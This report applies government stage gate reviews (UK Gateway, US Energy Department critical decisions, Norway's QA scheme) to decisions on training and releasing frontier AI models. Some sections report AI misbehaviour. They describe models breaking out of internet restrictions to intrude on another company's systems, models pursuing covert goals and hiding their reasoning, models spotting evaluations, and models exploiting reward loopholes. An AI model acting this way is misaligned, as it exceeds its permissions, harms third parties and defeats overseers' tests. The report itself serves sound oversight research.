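# Independent stage gate reviews for training and deploying frontier AI models

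## What a stage gate review is and where an AI model could face one

In a stage gate review, outsiders examine a project shortly before someone decides whether it may enter its next stage. Governments use these reviews for large, risky projects such as IT systems, warships and infrastructure. The UK introduced its Gateway reviews in 2001, and the US Department of Energy and the Norwegian government run similar schemes. Several other jurisdictions have since adopted the UK process, according to *Gateway Review Process*, a summary by GI Hub, an infrastructure body that the G20 set up. Companies that build the most capable AI models face similar decisions, such as whether to continue training a model or whether to release it. Some of those decisions could endanger people outside the project.

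Suppose a UK ministry is about to sign the main contract for a new computer system. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), which arranges reviews of high-risk projects, arranges for a small team, mostly civil servants with special accreditation, to review this one. *Undertaking Project and Programme Assurance Reviews* (2026), NISTA's briefing note for the people under review, describes the process. The team first reads the main documents and holds a planning meeting of about three hours, which the project's leaders join for part of the time. It then spends a few days interviewing the people who run the project and others with a stake in it. At the end of each day, the reviewers tell the person in charge what they are finding. On the last day they hand over a draft report with a red, amber or green rating and, as a guide, six to eight recommendations. The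 person in charge may correct errors of fact and grammar, but the rating is "non-negotiable". A red rating means the reviewers think the project should not go on until its major problems are under control.

### Review, approval and audit

The UK government's project delivery standard defines a gate as a decision point at a significant moment in a project, where someone confirms that the case for investing still holds. For each gate, the project must define the criteria, the decision makers, the people to consult and the type of review to hold before the decision. The approver may let the project proceed, send it back for revision, defer it or end it.

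The project owner (in UK government, the senior responsible owner) is accountable for whether the project meets its objectives. The approver is the person or body with the power to let the project through the gate. One person can be both, since a senior responsible owner makes some decisions alone and refers upwards only those that exceed their delegated authority.

A review gives the approver information. The National Audit Office's *Assurance for major projects* (2012) describes assurance as an independent assessment of whether the things a project needs to succeed are in place and working. Assurance has no power of its own, and the Major Projects Authority, which ran the UK's central reviews at the time, could not stop a project or withdraw its funding. The Treasury decided on funding, and project owners had to carry out the recommendations or formally declare why they had not. The UK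 government's *Digital Assurance Playbook* also separates assurance from approval, and uses "approval" for decisions such as moving from one delivery phase to the next.

NISTA tells project teams that a review "is not an audit" and that the reviewers are there to help the project succeed. An audit checks after the fact whether people followed the rules and whether the controls worked. For example, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that auditors read unredacted board minutes to determine whether any deployment went ahead despite documented, unresolved safety concerns. An auditor who finds such a case may help prevent another, but the model is already in use.

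### When reviewers look

The Gateway review is point-in-time assurance, in which reviewers make a single visit that the National Audit Office says typically takes no more than a week. In continuous assurance, reviewers work alongside the project team throughout and report independently to the project's funders and sponsors. A government can also order a review in response to an event, such as a project falling behind its plan. The UK's central system in 2012 had no continuous assurance because the Major Projects Authority did not think it had the resources for it.

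AI labs face the same choice between fixed-period, continuous and event-triggered reviews. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines reviews in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a lab's systems, staff and documents. A fixed period makes the cost predictable, but the lab may change its models, their permissions or its monitoring soon after the evaluators leave. A continuous presence lets evaluators review those changes, but it requires more staff, and evaluators who spend years beside a lab's employees may lose their independence. Event-triggered reviews use scarce evaluators when the risk has changed, but many of the triggers are visible only from inside the lab, so evaluators must rely on the lab to report them. The paper favours continuous assessment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced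 assessments with four outside organisations.

Continuous assurance is compatible with a gate. Reviewers who already know a lab's systems could advise the approver on the day of a decision, without the weeks of preparation that a visiting team needs.

### How a lab makes a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. It consists of a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Its abilities emerge from a training procedure that adjusts the weights a vast number of times in response to the model's mistakes, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can yet work out from a training plan everything the finished model will be able to do, which limits what a reviewer can learn from the plan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts,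 warns that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that researchers still understand the inner workings of models poorly.

Pretraining comes first. The lab collects and cleans an enormous body of text, images and other data, then trains the model on it. For text, this essentially means predicting what comes next, repeatedly. The run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. At a gate before the run, reviewers could examine the data, the planned scale, the security arrangements and the record of earlier models, but they would have no new model to test. The data merit review because they shape the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites evidence that the choice of pretraining data greatly affects what a system can do and tends to do. *Domestic frontier AI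 regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a gate at this stage. Companies would first notify the government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps need a regulator's approval, as they do for a rocket launch. This gate would come before the lab had spent most of the money, but reviewers would know less than at any later gate.

The lab then refines the base model, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and a scoring procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The scores may come from human preferences or automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right. If the scoring has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. The decision at this stage is whether to begin or continue the training run. Reviewers now have a model to test, because labs save copies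 of it, called checkpoints, along the way.

Charnock and colleagues give a reason to review a model before its last checkpoint. A model may start to follow its instructions outwardly while covertly pursuing another goal. Signs of this can increase during training and then disappear if the model stops stating such thoughts in its written reasoning, so evaluators who saw only the final version could miss them. Models also detect testing. During one phase of training for OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model remarked that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

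Next, the lab may use the model internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Staff and other AI systems use it to write code or do research. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) defines internal use more broadly to include public models that a lab runs internally with more access or weaker safety filters. Stix and colleagues expect labs to use the most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them. If only a planned release triggers a review, the systems that are never released will not be reviewed.

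A model can also cause harm before release. In 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI models got round restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The decision at this stage is who may use the model, and with what access to tools, data and networks. Evaluators can now test the whole model, but they have seen little of how it behaves over long periods of real work. OpenAI introduced a compulsory alignment test for its Astra model before wider internal use, to check whether the model pursues what its developers intend.

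At release, the lab combines the model with filters, tools and an interface and offers it to customers, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. Someone must decide whether to release it, in what form and to whom. Reviewers have far more evidence than at any earlier gate, including tests of the finished model and records of its internal use. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. Certainty can also take time. OpenAI first judged that Astra might have reached the company's critical level of cyberattack capability, then gathered more evidence, ran further tests and confirmed on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, that it had. An approver who had to decide between those two points would have had to rely on a suspicion.

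The form of release affects how serious an error is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three options for when risk remains unacceptable: adding safeguards, halting deployment and recalling the model. A company can recall a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published.

After release, the lab watches how people use the model, trains it further and connects it to new tools, so the system in use increasingly differs from the one reviewers examined. Real use provides the most informative evidence, although some of that evidence may be harm that has already happened. A gate at this stage needs a rule about what should reopen the decision. The triggers Charnock and colleagues suggest include major gains in capability, new tool access, changes to monitoring and serious incidents.

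In practice these steps overlap, and labs go back and forth between training and testing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes how AI researchers write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It objects to arguing only at the point of deployment, because this shows that a finished model passed its tests but leaves out whether the developers made careful decisions along the way. It also objects to splitting the argument into separate pieces, such as a safety case for pretraining alone, because each step affects the others. If these criticisms are right, a lab needs more than one gate, and reviewers at each gate need the records from earlier ones. The UK standard allows for this, since it sets a minimum of two stages and calls for more on riskier projects.

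### Delivery failure and danger

Governments built most of their gates to catch projects that would finish late, cost too much or fail to work. NISTA's *Guide to Preparing an Assurance Review Report* tells reviewers to base the colour rating on their confidence that the project will deliver on time, within its cost and to the required quality, including its benefits. The questions in NISTA's *International Gate 2 Review* (2026), a workbook for use overseas, mostly concern the business case, contracts, financing and management. Several cover environmental and social harm, and safety appears in a list of expectations for the project's sector. But a lab could finish a dangerous model on schedule and within budget. Unless the project's own quality requirements covered the danger, reviewers following the guide would have good reason to rate it green.

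Incentives also differ between government projects and AI labs. When a government project overruns, the government pays, so it has some reason to want bad news early. NISTA regards the owner as the "primary client" of the review. When a lab releases a dangerous model, much of the harm may fall on outsiders, while any delay hurts the lab itself. Problems are also harder to detect in AI models. An overspend usually shows up in budgets and invoices, but a dangerous capability may not show up until someone runs the right test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, which could let such capabilities go undetected.

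### What counts as catching an unsafe plan

At a gate, an approver considers a plan, which is a proposal to train a model in a certain way, to give staff or other AI systems access to it, or to release or change it. The plan is unsafe if carrying it out would create a serious danger. A review catches an unsafe plan when the reviewers see the fault and report it to someone with the power to change or stop the plan, and that person acts before the harm occurs. Acting can mean adding a safeguard, narrowing access or stopping the plan.

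Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold. Reviewers may test only the finished model and miss a warning sign that appeared halfway through training. They may find the fault but report it to a project owner who disagrees, when nobody else can intervene. They may also be too slow. NISTA asks for at least 12 weeks to find a suitable review team, and the follow-up review comes 8 to 12 weeks after a red mark. A pretraining run lasts weeks or months, so a lab could finish the run before the reviewers came back. After the Hugging Face break-in, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the models had done. Their findings may help prevent another such incident, but they came too late to catch this one.

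A review's effect also depends on what would have happened without it. If the lab's engineers had already found the flaw and planned to fix it, the reviewers only confirmed it. A review can also do some good without recording a catch, as when a manager fixes a plan because a review is coming. Outsiders can seldom observe either case directly, so the number of red marks or halted projects is a rough measure of how many bad plans a gate catches.

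## How government gateway and critical decision reviews are designed

The UK, the US Department of Energy and Norway assign outside reviewers different tasks. British reviewers spend a few days on documents and interviews, then give the project a colour rating. Department of Energy reviewers go through a long list of required documents, and on costly projects a separate team re-estimates the cost. In Norway, private consultants redo the project's economic analysis before the cabinet or parliament decides.

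### The UK's Gateway reviews

The Office of Government Commerce, a branch of the Treasury, introduced the reviews in 2001. The Major Projects Authority later took them over, followed by the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which has since merged with the National Infrastructure Commission to form NISTA. In its August 2026 assurance toolkit, NISTA notes that most of the guidance is unchanged and that some of it still carries its predecessor's name.

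Risk largely decides which projects get a review. In Northern Ireland, where the Department of Finance runs its own version of the process, the project team first fills in a Risk Potential Assessment. In central government, NISTA's reviews are mainly for the most complex and high-risk projects, and other reviewers can use the same templates for medium-risk ones. Because the team assesses its own project, a team that underrates its project's risk may avoid the toughest review. Northern Ireland also requires every project or programme worth £5 million or more to take part, however low its team rates the risk.

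There are six gates:

- **Gate 0, strategic assessment**, applies only to programmes, which are groups of related projects. Reviewers look at the programme's direction, its planned outcomes and the progress of its projects. They come at the start, during delivery and at the close.
- **Gate 1, business justification**, is the first review of a single project. According to NISTA's *Gate 1 Review*, reviewers examine the strategic outline case, an early version of the argument for spending the money, and confirm that the project's scope is clear.
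- **Gate 2, delivery strategy**, deals with how the project will buy or build what it needs.
- **Gate 3, investment decision**, comes before the government commits itself to the main contract.
- **Gate 4, readiness for service**, comes before the new system or building goes into use.
- **Gate 5, operational review and benefits realisation**, comes afterwards, when reviewers check whether the promised benefits are arriving.

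Governments can add questions to each gate. The workbooks for the project gates, up to NISTA's *Gate 5 Review*, now include tests on greenhouse gas emissions, climate adaptation and biodiversity. A government could add tests for danger to the public in the same way, without rebuilding the process, although it would need reviewers who understood the danger.

Treasury approval gives the reviews much of their force. Major projects need this approval at Gates 1, 2 and 3, according to GI Hub, and the Treasury often requires a review before granting it, so an owner who refused the review could lose the money. GI Hub lists no such approval at Gate 4, when the new service reaches the public. By then the government has spent most of the money, but much of an AI model's danger begins with wider use.

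#### The colour and who sees it

Since April 2021 reviewers have chosen between three colours. The guide for review teams still mentions an "Amber/Red" rating in one place, a leftover from an older scale with in-between marks. Each colour now comes with a recommendation, as NISTA sets out:

- **Green** means that success looks highly likely and the project is ready for the next stage.
- **Amber** means that there are significant problems but they look solvable. The project can go on with conditions, each with a deadline, and must report to NISTA and the Treasury when it has met them.
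- **Red** means that success looks unachievable as things stand. Besides bringing its major problems under control, the project needs someone to reconfirm that it is viable before it goes on.

Besides the schedule, cost and expected benefits, reviewers consider scope, governance, skills, management processes, outside dependencies and whether the organisation is ready for the change. The guide lets them use professional judgement about the chance of success "even though there may be no definitively clear evidence either way", and they do not add up scores. They must also rate the project as they found it, before anyone has acted on their recommendations, so promising to fix a problem should not improve the rating. A project can get both a green rating and an urgent recommendation if the team is confident that the project will succeed overall.

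This freedom to judge would matter in a safety review, because reviewers who could give a red rating only after proving a danger would have to pass many plans that worried them. But it also means that two competent teams might rate the same project differently, and an owner who dislikes the result can call it opinion.

A red rating also means that more people see the report. According to *OGC gateway review 0*, a page on the construction reference site Designing Buildings, the senior responsible owner commissioned the original reviews in confidence. Confidentiality encourages people to speak freely, but it also lets an owner withhold a bad report. Today NISTA carries out its reviews on behalf of the accounting officer, the senior official who answers to Parliament for a department's spending. After a red rating, NISTA sends the final report to that officer, the Treasury and officials in the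 Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. It then schedules another review, of the project's recovery plan.

### Critical decisions at the US Department of Energy

The US Department of Energy builds laboratories, particle accelerators and nuclear facilities, some of them for nuclear weapons work. Its rules for managing these projects are in *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026), better known as Order 413.3C. The Deputy Secretary approved the order on 5 August 2026, and it took effect immediately. It covers construction and equipment projects costing more than $50 million, or more than the legal threshold for "minor construction" if that is higher.

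A critical decision is an approval, and several reviews may feed into it. Each decision authorises the department to commit more resources, and the project must have completed the previous stage. Projects typically pass through five:

- **CD-0, mission need.** A program office (a division of the department, such as the Office of Science) shows that there is a gap between what it can do and what its goals require. It must describe the need without naming a particular building or technology, so that the choice stays open. The cost is a rough range at this point, but it determines how senior the approver must be.
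- **CD-1, choice of alternative and cost range.** The program office compares alternatives in an analysis independent of the contractor that would manage or carry out the construction. The project completes a conceptual design, which outsiders review, and a first assessment of its risks.
- **CD-2, performance baseline.** The approver fixes the scope, total cost, completion date and minimum performance by which the department will later judge the project. For most nuclear facilities, the design must be at least 90% complete.
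- **CD-3, start of construction.** The design is final and reviewers have checked that the project is ready to build. The project may now commit all the resources it needs within its approved budget.
- **CD-4, start of operations or completion.** The federal project director verifies that the project has met its performance targets. The approver signs a document comparing the final cost and date with the original baseline.

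For projects that cost $1 billion or more, or that involve first-of-a-kind engineering, each critical technology must meet a minimum level on a nine-level readiness scale. Before CD-1 it must reach level 4, which roughly means that it works in a laboratory. Before CD-2 it must reach level 7, because a project cannot fix its price and schedule while an essential part is still experimental. Level 7 usually means that a full-scale prototype works in realistic conditions.

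Some events reopen a decision. If the top of the cost range grows by more than half between CD-1 and CD-2, the program office must reconsider its choice of alternative. If the project later cannot meet its baseline, the approver must decide specifically whether to terminate the project or set a new baseline. Before that decision, the program office must commission an independent analysis of the root causes and write a plan to correct them. The triggers for these reviews are written down in advance, and some researchers propose event-triggered reviews of this kind for AI labs.

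#### Reviews and second estimates

The department considers a reviewing office "independent" if the sponsor responsible for the project does not supervise, direct or control it. An office can qualify even if it belongs to the same department as the sponsor and reports to the same under secretary.

More expensive projects are reviewed by people further removed from the program. Before CD-2, a project support office close to the program can carry out an independent project review for projects under $300 million. For projects of $300 million or more, the central Office of Project Management runs an external independent review and hires experts from outside the department to help. At CD-3, the central office's external review is required only for projects of $1 billion or more. Smaller projects get an independent project review, which the approver can waive if the project gives a justification.

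Projects of $300 million or more also get peer reviews at least once a year after CD-1, which provides close to continuous assurance between the gates. Specialists from elsewhere in the department and its contractors examine the technology, management, cost and scope. The department wants the same people to return where possible, because they already know the project.

Independent reviewers check cost most closely. Under the order, a project owner should never be the only estimator at any stage, because of the "inherent conflict of interest", and the second estimator should come from outside the line manager's chain of command. In an independent cost review, outsiders examine the assumptions and methods behind the project's own figure. In an independent cost estimate, they use the same technical and procurement information to produce their own figure. The Office of Project Management must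 prepare an independent cost estimate before CD-2 and CD-3 for projects of $100 million or more. Similarly, an outsider checking an AI lab's test for dangerous capabilities can read the lab's report or run the test again.

Congress has enforced the use of these estimates through its annual spending acts, which have barred the department from using funds to approve CD-2 or CD-3 on construction projects above $100 million until a separate independent cost estimate exists for that decision. Because the condition is written into law, officials cannot waive it to save time.

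#### Who approves

Costlier projects need approval from more senior officials. The Deputy Secretary, the department's second-highest official, approves every critical decision on projects of $1 billion or more. Under secretaries approve decisions on projects from $300 million up to $1 billion, and the heads of program offices approve decisions on smaller ones. All of them can delegate this authority, but CD-0 approval cannot be delegated below the head of a program office.

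The Energy Systems Acquisition Advisory Board, a panel of senior officials, advises the Deputy Secretary on the largest projects and records its votes on recommendations. A separate committee of project specialists analyses the proposal beforehand, and its minutes must note any dissent. These records make it harder for an approver to claim later that nobody objected.

However, the board is less independent of the approver than of the project, because the Deputy Secretary chairs it. For projects below $1 billion, the approver appoints and chairs a similar board. Its members can come from the approver's organisation, but at least one must come from outside it.

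The Office of Project Management also rates every project green, yellow or red each month and reports the rating to the Deputy Secretary. Green means that the project should meet its baseline, yellow that it may miss part of it, and red that it will probably need a new baseline or is departing from its plan. The office rates each project against its *current* baseline, so a late project can turn green again once the approver has accepted a later date. Green ratings are therefore weak evidence of how closely projects followed their original plans.

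#### The separate line for nuclear safety

Nuclear facilities in the department's three main hazard categories need a second set of approvals. By CD-0, the head of the program office must appoint a Safety Basis Approval Authority, an official who approves the documents showing how the facility will be safe. The project then needs a safety design strategy before CD-1, progressively fuller safety analyses as the design develops, and a final analysis with binding technical limits before CD-4. An independent review before CD-1 checks, among other things, whether the safety measures would be so costly or complicated that the department should choose another design.

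Another review before CD-2 checks whether the safety documents are complete and accurate enough for the next stage, and whether the team has qualified people with time to do the safety work. The department's Chief of Nuclear Safety must agree to the safety design strategy. For defence facilities, the corresponding official only gives written advice. There is also a start-up review before operations begin.

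Under this arrangement, a project can be on time and on budget and still lack a signature it needs. The safety official is still not an outsider, because the program head who appoints the official is also responsible for delivering the project.

### What Order 413.3C changed

Order 413.3C replaced Order 413.3B, which was last revised in June 2023, and moved some decisions down the hierarchy. *Department of Energy Project Management 413.3B* (Spillman, 2025), a set of slides for a contractor, summarises the older order, under which the Deputy Secretary's automatic role began at $750 million. The threshold is now $1 billion, so a project costing $800 million goes to an under secretary unless the Deputy Secretary asks for it.

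The project cost at which the order applies, formerly fixed at $50 million, can now rise with the legal threshold for minor construction. Under secretaries could already apply the order to smaller nuclear and first-of-a-kind projects, down to $10 million. They can still do so, now with no stated minimum, and can also apply it to some other projects. The new order also allows some permanent construction, such as pouring concrete or erecting steel, before CD-3 if the design is mature enough and either the local office or the approver agrees. Spillman's account of the decision sequence doesn't include this step. Starting early saves time, but the approver at CD-3 may then be deciding on a building that is already under construction.

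The list of management principles has grown from twelve to sixteen. The first three concern using only processes that add value, copying good commercial practice and working with urgency. The timing fits a wider campaign, in which the department released revisions or cancellations of about 58 directives in August 2026. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) describes the aim as less time on "duplicative, burdensome processes" without compromising safety or security.

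#### Earning an exemption

A program office with a good record can escape some of the requirements. The idea is older than the new order, since the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE O 413.3B* (2010) already had an exemption for offices that met set criteria. Under Order 413.3C an office must meet three conditions:

- It has its own project support office, with procedures that the central Office of Project Management has validated.
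- It has more than five active projects past CD-2 at any time in the current financial year.
- Over a rolling three-year period, it has finished 90% of its projects within 10% of their original cost and schedule, for the scope approved at CD-2.

The Deputy Secretary must approve the exemption and can exclude particular projects from it, such as high-profile ones. Authority over critical decisions then moves to the head of the program office, whose own support staff take over work the central office would normally do. The program office must still report every month and send its decision documents to the central office, and independent cost reviews and estimates continue. If the program office no longer meets the conditions, the Deputy Secretary must withdraw the exemption, and the program office has six months to return to the ordinary rules.

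Using the original baseline stops an office from improving its record by resetting targets halfway through. The office could still ask for generous budgets and late deadlines at the outset. The independent estimates guard against padded costs, but there is less protection against padded schedules once the central office has stepped back.

A record of finishing projects on time and within budget is also poor evidence that the next one will be safe. The order partly accounts for this, since an exempt office must still meet every nuclear safety requirement and defence nuclear facilities cannot have the exemption. A lab that wanted lighter reviews because it had released several models without trouble would be making a similar claim, and it would be sensible not to exempt it from checks on its most dangerous capabilities.

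Besides giving authority to program heads, the department can delegate control of projects below $300 million, and in some cases larger, low-risk projects, to the contractor that runs a national laboratory or site. The contractor then gives the program office a plan, performance targets and progress milestones. The contractor both directs the project and does the work, and the department relies more heavily on what the contractor reports.

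### Norway's two external reviews

Norway built its scheme in two steps, the first aimed at cost overruns. Volden's *The Norwegian governance scheme for major public investment projects* traces it to a 1999 study of state investments. In 2000 the government began to require an outside review of a project's costs and management before parliament voted on it. In 2005 it added a review of the project's concept at an earlier stage. According to the Concept Research Programme's *Bakgrunn for ordningen*, the government did so because it had come to see the choice of concept as its most important decision as owner. A cost review can find that a planned tunnel has a sound budget even when a ferry would have met the need.

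The current rules, set out in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The State project model* (2025), took effect in November 2025. They apply to most state investments above 1 billion kroner and to digital projects above 300 million. The government lowered the digital threshold in 2019 because, as its *Veileder digitaliseringsprosjekter i statens prosjektmodell* explains, it considered digital projects of that size at least as complex and risky as physical projects with far larger budgets. Cost is an easy trigger to apply, but the government judged that the earlier threshold missed risky digital projects.

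Several rules make the threshold difficult to avoid. Ministries must add together closely linked projects and count all sources of funding. They must also include the cost of the equipment, training and reorganisation that the investment needs to work. A ministry that plans to rent a building also needs a review if the total future rent is high enough.

#### Choosing the concept

The responsible ministry first orders a concept appraisal, a study that describes the problem, needs and goals and explores different ways to meet them. The study must compare doing nothing with at least two alternatives that differ in concept, using a cost-benefit analysis that includes effects that can't be given a monetary value. If the choice is between a road and a railway, for example, comparing two routes for the same road would not be enough.

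The consultants then carry out the first external review, called QA1. According to Volden, they check the study for inconsistencies and missed opportunities, and make their own analyses of uncertainty and of costs and benefits. Within six months of their final report, the minister must bring the government a recommendation, a plan for further work or a proposal to stop, and the cabinet decides. No review is needed if the ministry has already dropped the project after its own study.

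#### Costs and management

After the cabinet has chosen a concept, the project team prepares a detailed plan, a cost estimate and a management case, which sets out how the project will work, who has authority and how the team will deal with uncertainty. The team also logs each significant change, the reason for it and who decided it, so that later reviewers can trace how a modest proposal became expensive.

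The second external review, QA2, covers the cost estimate and the management case. The consultants do their own uncertainty analysis and recommend budgets. They express the results as P50, the cost the project has an even chance of staying within, and P85, the cost it has an 85% chance of staying within. Parliament normally sets the ceiling at P85, minus the savings from a list of cuts the project could make if necessary. The agency normally has to aim for P50.

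Suppose the analysis puts a tunnel's P50 at 2 billion kroner and its P85 at 2.4 billion, and the project has listed 100 million kroner of possible cuts. Parliament would set a ceiling of 2.3 billion, while the agency would try to build the tunnel for 2 billion. The 300 million difference is a reserve for unexpected costs. Norwegian decision-makers get a range and a probability, which they can later compare with the actual cost. A British colour rating is quicker to read, but it is harder to check afterwards whether an amber rating was right.

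#### Hiring the consultants

The Ministry of Finance chooses a pool of consultants through a public tender, normally every four years. The current agreement dates from September 2023 and covers seven consortia, according to the Concept Research Programme's *QA scheme*. For each review, the Ministry of Finance and the ministry responsible for the project jointly commission a member of the pool. The project's ministry is financially responsible for that contract, according to the programme's *Dagens ordning*.

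The ministry under review therefore pays the reviewer but cannot choose it alone. Consultants who want further work have to satisfy the Ministry of Finance, which has its own interest in hearing that a project is too expensive. The ministry under review still controls the timing, because it decides when its study or plan is ready for review.

Exemptions are narrow for projects within the scheme. The Ministry of Finance can waive the concept study and QA1 when a project lacks two real alternatives to compare, and the cabinet settles any disagreement. The ministry grants no exemptions from QA2. Some organisations are outside the scheme, including the regional health authorities and the state's direct investments in petroleum. The state companies that build roads and railways need the concept review but arrange the later quality assurance themselves.

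Norway also requires projects to send a closing report and the reports from both reviews to the Concept Research Programme, a university group that the Ministry of Finance funds to study the scheme. The closing report records how the project met its objectives, so researchers can compare a reviewer's forecast with the outcome.

### The three schemes side by side

In all three schemes the reviewers only advise, so the approver's independence from the project matters. Norway's cabinet and parliament rank well above the ministry proposing the project. At the US Department of Energy, the approver of a smaller project may be the head of the program that asked for it. In the UK, the project owner can make some decisions alone, and the Treasury is the main outside check on the rest.

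| | UK Gateway reviews | US Department of Energy | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is it mandatory?** | Often, because Treasury approval of major projects may depend on it; compulsory from £5 million in Northern Ireland | Yes, generally above $50 million, with exemptions for offices that earn them | Yes, above 1 billion kroner, or 300 million for digital projects; some state bodies are outside the scheme |
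| **Who chooses the reviewer?** | NISTA, for the reviews it arranges | The central project office for external reviews; the program's side for many smaller ones | The Ministry of Finance and the responsible ministry together, from a pool the Ministry of Finance has hired |
| **Who pays?** | Government; most reviewers are civil servants | The department, which also hires outside experts; peer reviewers' home sites cover their costs | The responsible ministry |
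| **Who reads the report?** | The owner; after a red, also the accounting officer, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office | The project team, the approver, the advisory board and the central project office | Both ministries, which use it to advise the cabinet; researchers also receive it |
| **Is it published?** | The original design was confidential | The steps after each decision require internal filing, not publication | The rules require a copy for researchers but not general publication |
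| **Who can stop the project?** | The approver, or the Treasury by refusing approval | The approver, or Congress by withholding money | The cabinet, or parliament by refusing the budget |

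## When a gate can catch a bad plan: a simple model

Outside reviewers know less about a project than the people running it and have less time to study it, so they can help only if something keeps insiders from seeing or reporting a fault. Research on forecasting and large projects points to three possible causes: over-optimism, deliberate understatement of costs and risks, and reluctance to abandon a project that has already cost a lot.

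### Why insiders miss or hide faults

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) described the "planning fallacy": people underestimate how long a project will take or what it will cost, even when their earlier projects overran. Kahneman and Tversky traced this to an "internal approach", in which planners think through the parts of their own project and find each possible mishap unlikely. But if a project faces ten independent mishaps, each with a 5% chance, there is a 40% chance that at least one will happen. They suggested asking instead how long such projects usually take. Reference class forecasting applies the same idea by starting from the outcomes of similar past projects. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg) examines its first use in project management, for a tram line in Edinburgh.

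Outsiders can take this wider view more easily, because knowing a case in detail and being intensely involved in it both make past cases seem less relevant. Reviewers who stay inside an AI lab for a long time could lose this advantage.

The wider view also needs past cases for comparison, and Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasts have almost none. They suggested that forecasters can sometimes solve this by predicting a different quantity, such as the percentage by which a project will exceed its budget. Similarly, a reviewer at a lab can't look up how dangerous the next model will be, but could check how often the lab's earlier forecasts of its models' abilities were too low.

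Insiders may also know about a problem and hide it. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of them, and the average overrun across all projects was 28%. Estimates had not improved in 70 years. The paper argues that honest mistakes would include overestimates as well as underestimates and would shrink with experience, so lying is the best explanation, though it does not claim final proof. It also cites interviews by Martin Wachs in which planners, engineers and economists admitted they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors.

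The lack of improvement is weaker evidence of lying than it looks, because Kahneman and Tversky found that the planning fallacy persists despite experience and even penalties for underestimating. The sample also includes only projects that went ahead. If some honest estimates are too high and others too low, but governments prefer projects that look cheap, the projects they build will still overrun on average. The data are good reason for decision-makers to distrust a project's own estimates, but they don't show how many of those estimates were lies.

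The difference matters to a reviewer because someone hiding a risk, unlike an honest optimist, will not hand over the evidence. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) treats deliberate understatement as the more relevant explanation where political and organisational pressure is high. Competition between AI labs creates this kind of pressure. Promoters may leave out safety concerns as well as costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that a project is more likely to survive if its promoters initially ignore such concerns.

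Money already spent gives insiders another reason to continue. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students who had chosen an investment that turned out badly put more new money into it than students who had taken over someone else's choice. Outside reviewers have no earlier decision to defend. At an AI lab, the pressure to continue is probably strongest just before release, when the lab has already paid for the training and reviewers have the most evidence.

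### Three conditions for a catch

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. It turns the conditions for catching an unsafe plan into probabilities:

**Chance of a catch = chance that the fault is knowable at the gate × chance that reviewers find a knowable fault × chance that the approver acts on the finding**

With values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the chance that the gate stops an unsafe plan is 0.21. Of 100 unsafe plans, 70 have a fault that someone could discover at the gate. Reviewers find the fault in 42 of those, and the approver acts on 21. The other 79 go ahead, 30 because nobody could have discovered the fault at the gate, 28 because the reviewers missed it and 21 because the approver did not act.

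Perfect reviewers would raise the chance of catching an unsafe plan to only 0.35. An approver who always acted would raise it to 0.42, even with the same reviews. With both, 30 of the 100 unsafe plans would still get through, and only better tests or a later gate could catch them.

If a plan goes through three gates and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one catch is 1 − 0.79³, or about 0.51. But the misses may have a common cause. The same approver may be unwilling to act each time, or every team may use a test that cannot reveal the fault. The table shows how much of the benefit of extra gates remains when some of the conditions have the same outcome at every gate.

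| What stays the same at all three gates | Chance of a catch |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.51 |
| Whether the fault is knowable | 0.46 |
| Whether the approver will act | 0.40 |
| Both of these | 0.33 |
| Everything | 0.21 |

In the last row, the second and third gates add nothing. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives an example of a shared blind spot in finance. The stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, so repeating them would not have revealed the danger. This is a reason for AI labs to change the tests, the reviewers and the decision-maker from gate to gate.

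### False alarms

Reviewers also raise concerns about safe plans. Suppose that 5% of plans are unsafe, and that reviewers flag 60% of the unsafe plans and 20% of the safe ones. Among 1,000 plans, 50 are unsafe and reviewers flag 30 of them. They also flag 190 of the 950 safe plans. Only 30 of the 220 flagged plans, or about 14%, are unsafe.

This calculation treats every fault as knowable. If only 70% are, as in the model above, reviewers flag 21 unsafe plans and the share of flags that are correct falls to about 10%.

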